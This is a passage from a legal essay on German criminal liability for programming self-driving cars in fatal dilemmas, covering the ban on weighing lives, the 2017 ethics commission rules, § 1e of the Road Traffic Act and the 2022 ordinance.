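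Wörner treats Kohler's driver separately because everyone in front of him is already in danger, a group she calls a community of danger. A programmer has a duty towards every member of the group to make the car avoid them if possible. But on the prevailing view, killing some members to save the others is unlawful, because somebody has to select who dies. Lawyers apply this even to conjoined twins and roped climbers, whatever each person's chances of survival.

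Wörner sees a possible way around this for cars, though. Suppose the software contains only a general command to swerve and avoid a collision, and the swerve could hit nobody outside the danger zone. If the car tries to miss the whole group and still kills one person, she thinks the case would come closer to negligence, limited by permitted risk. She leaves the details for another article. They matter because a car that steers for the widest gap and a car that selects the fewest victims may follow exactly the same path. The two would differ in what the programmer told the car to do, and perhaps in whether he foresaw who would be standing at the edge of the gap.

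### The cars themselves and the ban on weighing lives

In a 2017 criminal law journal article, Sander and Hollering warned against approving self-driving cars too hastily. Mitsch cites them for the view that a fatal dilemma could make the people responsible liable for intentional homicide. Wörner reads them as opposing any use of such cars, because they believe the cars will never be able to resolve dilemmas satisfactorily. That position goes well beyond Engländer's, since he asks how a manufacturer may program the cars and does not want to keep them off the road.

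Hörnle and Wohlers found this warning too pessimistic in 2018. They also called for lawyers to discuss the ban on weighing lives critically, drawing on individual cases and opinion surveys, and accused others of blocking that discussion. Wörner replies that they don't address the weighty opposing arguments, and she doubts that opinion polls should determine how far the law protects life.

Joerden defends the ban for cars but doubts whether it should hold in extreme cases. In Hilgendorf's volume, he imagines a hijacked plane heading for a nuclear power station beside a large city, and asks who would listen to a defence minister who explained afterwards that shooting it down would have been unconstitutional. He suggests treating the ban as a rule for peacetime and keeping it where the difference in numbers is relatively small. He doesn't say how small, but he would keep it for a choice between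 one child and five people in a car.

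## What have the 2017 ethics rules and the 2021 statute settled?

While criminal lawyers debated these questions, the federal transport minister asked a commission to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. It began work on 30 September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. Its other 13 members included an auxiliary bishop, the president of the motorists' club ADAC and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Hilgendorf led the working group on unavoidable harm. The ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules and its reasons for them in *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017). The rules are not binding, but parliament drew on them for a 2021 statute.

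### Rules 7 to 9

Under rule 7, a car should accept damage to property or animals if this spares people from injury. § 34 leads to the same result, since it allows the switchman to send the wagon into a flock of sheep. The commission recognized that the rule could go wrong, for instance if the damaged property is a tanker that starts to leak. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it will do the most good in most cases. Engländer's duty concerns only choices between human lives, so it doesn't conflict with rule 7.

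Rule 8 deals with real dilemmas. The commission agrees with Engländer that a human driver who kills one person to save another acts unlawfully, though perhaps not culpably. But courts reach such judgments afterwards and consider the special circumstances. The commission concludes that nobody can program these decisions in a way that is "ethisch zweifelsfrei" (beyond ethical doubt). Engländer draws a firmer conclusion from the same law, because he relies on the unlawfulness of the killing and not on the driver's possible excuse. A car still needs some instruction, and a manufacturer could not work out from rule 8 alone what to write.

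Rule 9 is more definite and strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal characteristics such as age, sex or physical condition. Engländer's duty doesn't mention such distinctions, but the ban on weighing lives, on which he relies, already excludes them. Rule 9's prohibition matters most in practice where the car cannot simply stay on course, as at the T-junction with failed brakes.

The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and Engländer agrees with this too. The commission explains that nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others, even if nothing else would save them. It also classifies every killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong, "ausnahmslos" (without exception). Taken literally, this is stricter than Engländer's position, under which defensive necessity would make some killings lawful. The commission was probably thinking of victims who had nothing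 to do with the danger.

The next sentence of rule 9 is harder to reconcile with this. Under it, general programming to reduce the number of people injured "kann vertretbar sein" (may be justifiable). The commission, which had heard Nida-Rümelin as an expert in January 2017, adopts the argument from lower risk and the comparison to vaccination. It adds the condition that the programming lower every road user's risk to the same degree, but refuses to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

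The two statements can be read together if we separate general settings from particular targets. On this reading, a manufacturer may choose speeds, distances and braking so that fewer people get hurt, but may not program the car to steer at a bystander because he is alone. Engländer could accept that. However, the commission goes further in its reasoning and mentions minimizing deaths as a permissible aim. The text looks like a compromise between members who disagreed.

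For people whose lives are already in immediate danger, the commission considers it defensible to require the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people, but says that its members had not finished discussing this or agreed on every point. Under that rule, a car at the T-junction with one pedestrian on the left and two on the right would turn left, whereas Engländer's duty does not determine which way it should turn.

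Finally, under rule 9, people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not. This is the closest the commission comes to Engländer's main conclusion. If a car can avoid a fallen tree only by killing a pedestrian on the footpath, both the commission and Engländer would have it hit the tree. But they define the protected group differently. If the car could avoid the tree only by swerving into a careful motorcyclist in the oncoming lane, Engländer would protect the motorcyclist because he did not cause this danger. Under rule 9, the motorcyclist might count as someone who helps create the risks of traffic, and would then have to rely on the ban on offsetting for protection.

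The commission also discusses a car that can avoid children playing on a hillside road only by driving over a cliff. The commission does not decide the case, but it denies that the occupant has a duty to sacrifice himself, and it worries about a programmer making this choice for him. Engländer's exception might allow the car to stay on the road, since the danger comes from the children.

The commission uses the example of an airbag to explain the manufacturer's responsibility. If an airbag goes off by mistake and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. This resembles Engländer's use of permitted risk for a car that does not swerve. But the airbag example works better for malfunctions, because a car that hits the tree is doing what its makers intended.

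### What § 1e requires

Parliament added §§ 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act in July 2021. These sections allow driverless cars in operating areas that an authority has approved. Engineers call this Level 4 automation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

Such a car must have an accident-avoidance system, and § 1e(2) no. 2 sets three requirements for it. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not apply any further "Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (weighting by personal characteristics). Parliament thus adopted rule 7 and part of rule 9, but not the ban on offsetting victims or the rule about uninvolved people.

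These requirements were still in place in mid-2026. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, restated them in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), completed on 28 May. Another government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), would amend the Road Traffic Act as part of a plan to reduce bureaucracy. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, had until 25 September 2026 to respond.

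**An occupant against a pedestrian.** Sitting in the car is hardly a personal characteristic like age or sex, so § 1e alone might not stop a manufacturer from favouring its customers. A Mercedes representative had once announced that the company's self-driving cars would do that. The government closed this gap with an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Under the ordinance, if saving the occupants' lives means endangering the lives of people outside, protecting those people must not be "nachrangig" (subordinate) to protecting the occupants.

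A car that always swerved to save its user would break this rule, while one that always hit the tree, as Engländer requires, would comply. But the rule only forbids ranking the pedestrian below the user, so a car that treated them as equals might also comply. It could choose at random, or swerve if hitting the tree would almost certainly kill the user and swerving would probably not kill the pedestrian. The ordinance even requires the car to weigh the risks to everyone affected, though it sets no numerical limit on the risk to a pedestrian.

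The ordinance is stricter than Engländer's view in one respect, because it protects "other" road users with no exception for those who caused the danger. If the pedestrian had carelessly felled the tree himself, Engländer might let the manufacturer put the user first.

If five people are on the road and one is on the footpath, neither the statute nor the ordinance specifies what the car should do. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a system for "reducing harm" should steer at the one. A critic could answer that parliament would not have used such a general phrase to overturn the ban on weighing lives, and that § 1e, like any other statute, must be compatible with human dignity. The critic has the better argument on criminal law, but the text would allow the authorities to approve either design.

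The same gap exists if four people are in the car and one is on the footpath. The ordinance forbids favouring the four because they are occupants, but it doesn't clearly forbid favouring them because they outnumber the pedestrian. Engländer's rule would have the car hit the tree.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles also leaves open whether the number of people at risk may count. It bars weighting people by personal characteristics and giving people outside the car less protection than those inside. It requires manufacturers to minimise risks and consider how vulnerable road users are.

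### Which collision rules may parliament make?

Two years before the statute, the public lawyer Antje von Ungern-Sternberg asked in *Tod durch Algorithmus* (2019) whether the constitution would allow parliament to be more specific. She notes that German law already distributes mortal risks in advance, by setting criteria for allocating donor organs and by letting the police shoot a hostage-taker if nothing else will save the hostage. In her view, whether a decision by algorithm is compatible with dignity depends on the criteria the algorithm uses.

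She excludes personal characteristics, as rule 9 and the later statute do. An 88-year-old has the same right to life as an 18-year-old, even though he can expect fewer years of life. But she would let the software use such characteristics to predict injuries. According to one set of crash statistics she quotes, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the other car. Ignoring this would put older people at a disadvantage, but using it means the car will more often steer towards the young, who are more likely to survive. It is doubtful whether § 1e allows this, though one can argue that it only forbids valuing lives differently.

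Von Ungern-Sternberg also rejects any preference for the occupants. She cites Engländer (pp. 609–610) on the excuse for a driver who kills to save himself, but replies that someone in a self-driving car makes no such decision and resembles a passenger on a train or plane. Engländer likewise refuses to transfer the driver's excuse to the manufacturer. But equality only rules out favoring the occupants, whereas Engländer requires the car to leave the danger where it is.

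The two disagree about whether the number of people killed should matter. Von Ungern-Sternberg would let parliament require cars to kill as few people as possible. She argues that such a rule spreads the risks of driving so as to protect life, and that chance determines whether someone is in the larger or smaller group. She also points out that letting events take their course is itself a decision that harms somebody. The number of lives already matters elsewhere in the law, for example when doctors use triage after a disaster or when a court sentences someone who has killed several people.

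These examples support her only in part. In triage, rescuers decide whom to rescue first, but they do not move a danger onto someone who was safe. Membership of the smaller group is also not entirely random, because a person who usually walks alone will be in it more often than someone who takes the bus. The commission's condition that everyone's risk must fall to the same degree is therefore quite demanding. Her argument is strongest when considered in terms of probabilities. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of a dangerous gas to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. But even there, the rescuers were trying to save the people they put at risk.

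She doesn't think parliament has to count lives. It could instead let a random generator decide, or disadvantage people who break traffic rules, such as a pedestrian who crosses on red. The second option would resemble Engländer's exception, but it depends on a breach of duty, which she doubts cars could reliably detect. Parliament could also forbid cars to leave the carriageway in a dilemma, so that they behave almost as if on rails. That would put much of Engländer's answer into a statute, though as a political choice that parliament could later change.

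One of her footnotes also concerns the human driver. Wörner says that the supra-statutory excuse covers someone who diverts a danger onto uninvolved people. Von Ungern-Sternberg, citing Engländer (p. 610), believes the prevailing view probably denies it to such a person and limits it to a community of danger. A driver who steers at a bystander to save a group therefore has a less certain defence than the textbook treatment of the switchman suggests.

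### Would compliance protect a manufacturer?

German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so the accused would be engineers and managers. § 1e would help them in some cases but would not give them immunity, because it sets conditions for approving a car and does not make any killing lawful.

If a car brakes, stays in its lane and kills its occupant, compliance is good evidence that its makers took due care. They could then rely on permitted risk, as Engländer proposes. A court could still convict them of negligent homicide if they had hidden a fault from the authorities or ignored later warnings.

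The case is harder if an approved car steers at one pedestrian to spare five. The makers could argue that the statute required them to reduce harm and that the Federal Motor Transport Authority had checked their design. In Engländer's view, they would still have committed an unlawful killing. A court that shared von Ungern-Sternberg's view of the constitution would be freer to disagree, but it would still need a criminal-law ground for acquittal, such as Hilgendorf's theory of permitted risk.

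Even if the killing was unlawful, the makers might escape punishment if they mistakenly believed it was lawful. Under § 17 of the Criminal Code, a person who could not have avoided such a mistake acts without culpability. Official approval would support this defence, provided the authority knew about the rule for numbers. Makers who knew that many criminal lawyers considered the swerve unlawful would find it harder to rely on this defence.

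Von Ungern-Sternberg called criminal liability for such programming unsettled in 2019, and cited four articles by criminal lawyers but no court judgment. Courts and prosecutors have had few occasions to settle it since. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste found in May 2026 that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 cars had reached German roads in significant numbers. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain situations but can ask the driver to take over. The collision rules in § 1e do not apply to Level 3. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, because the systems cost too much and few customers wanted them.

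Level 4 vehicles mostly run in trials, such as those of driverless buses in several German cities. The ordinance lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority grant exemptions from § 1e for trials, but these would not exempt anyone from homicide law. Some German manufacturers planned to put robotaxis on the market in 2026. After a fatal accident, the victim's family could claim compensation from the vehicle's keeper and insurer without proving fault, so a civil case might well end without a court examining how the car chose its path.
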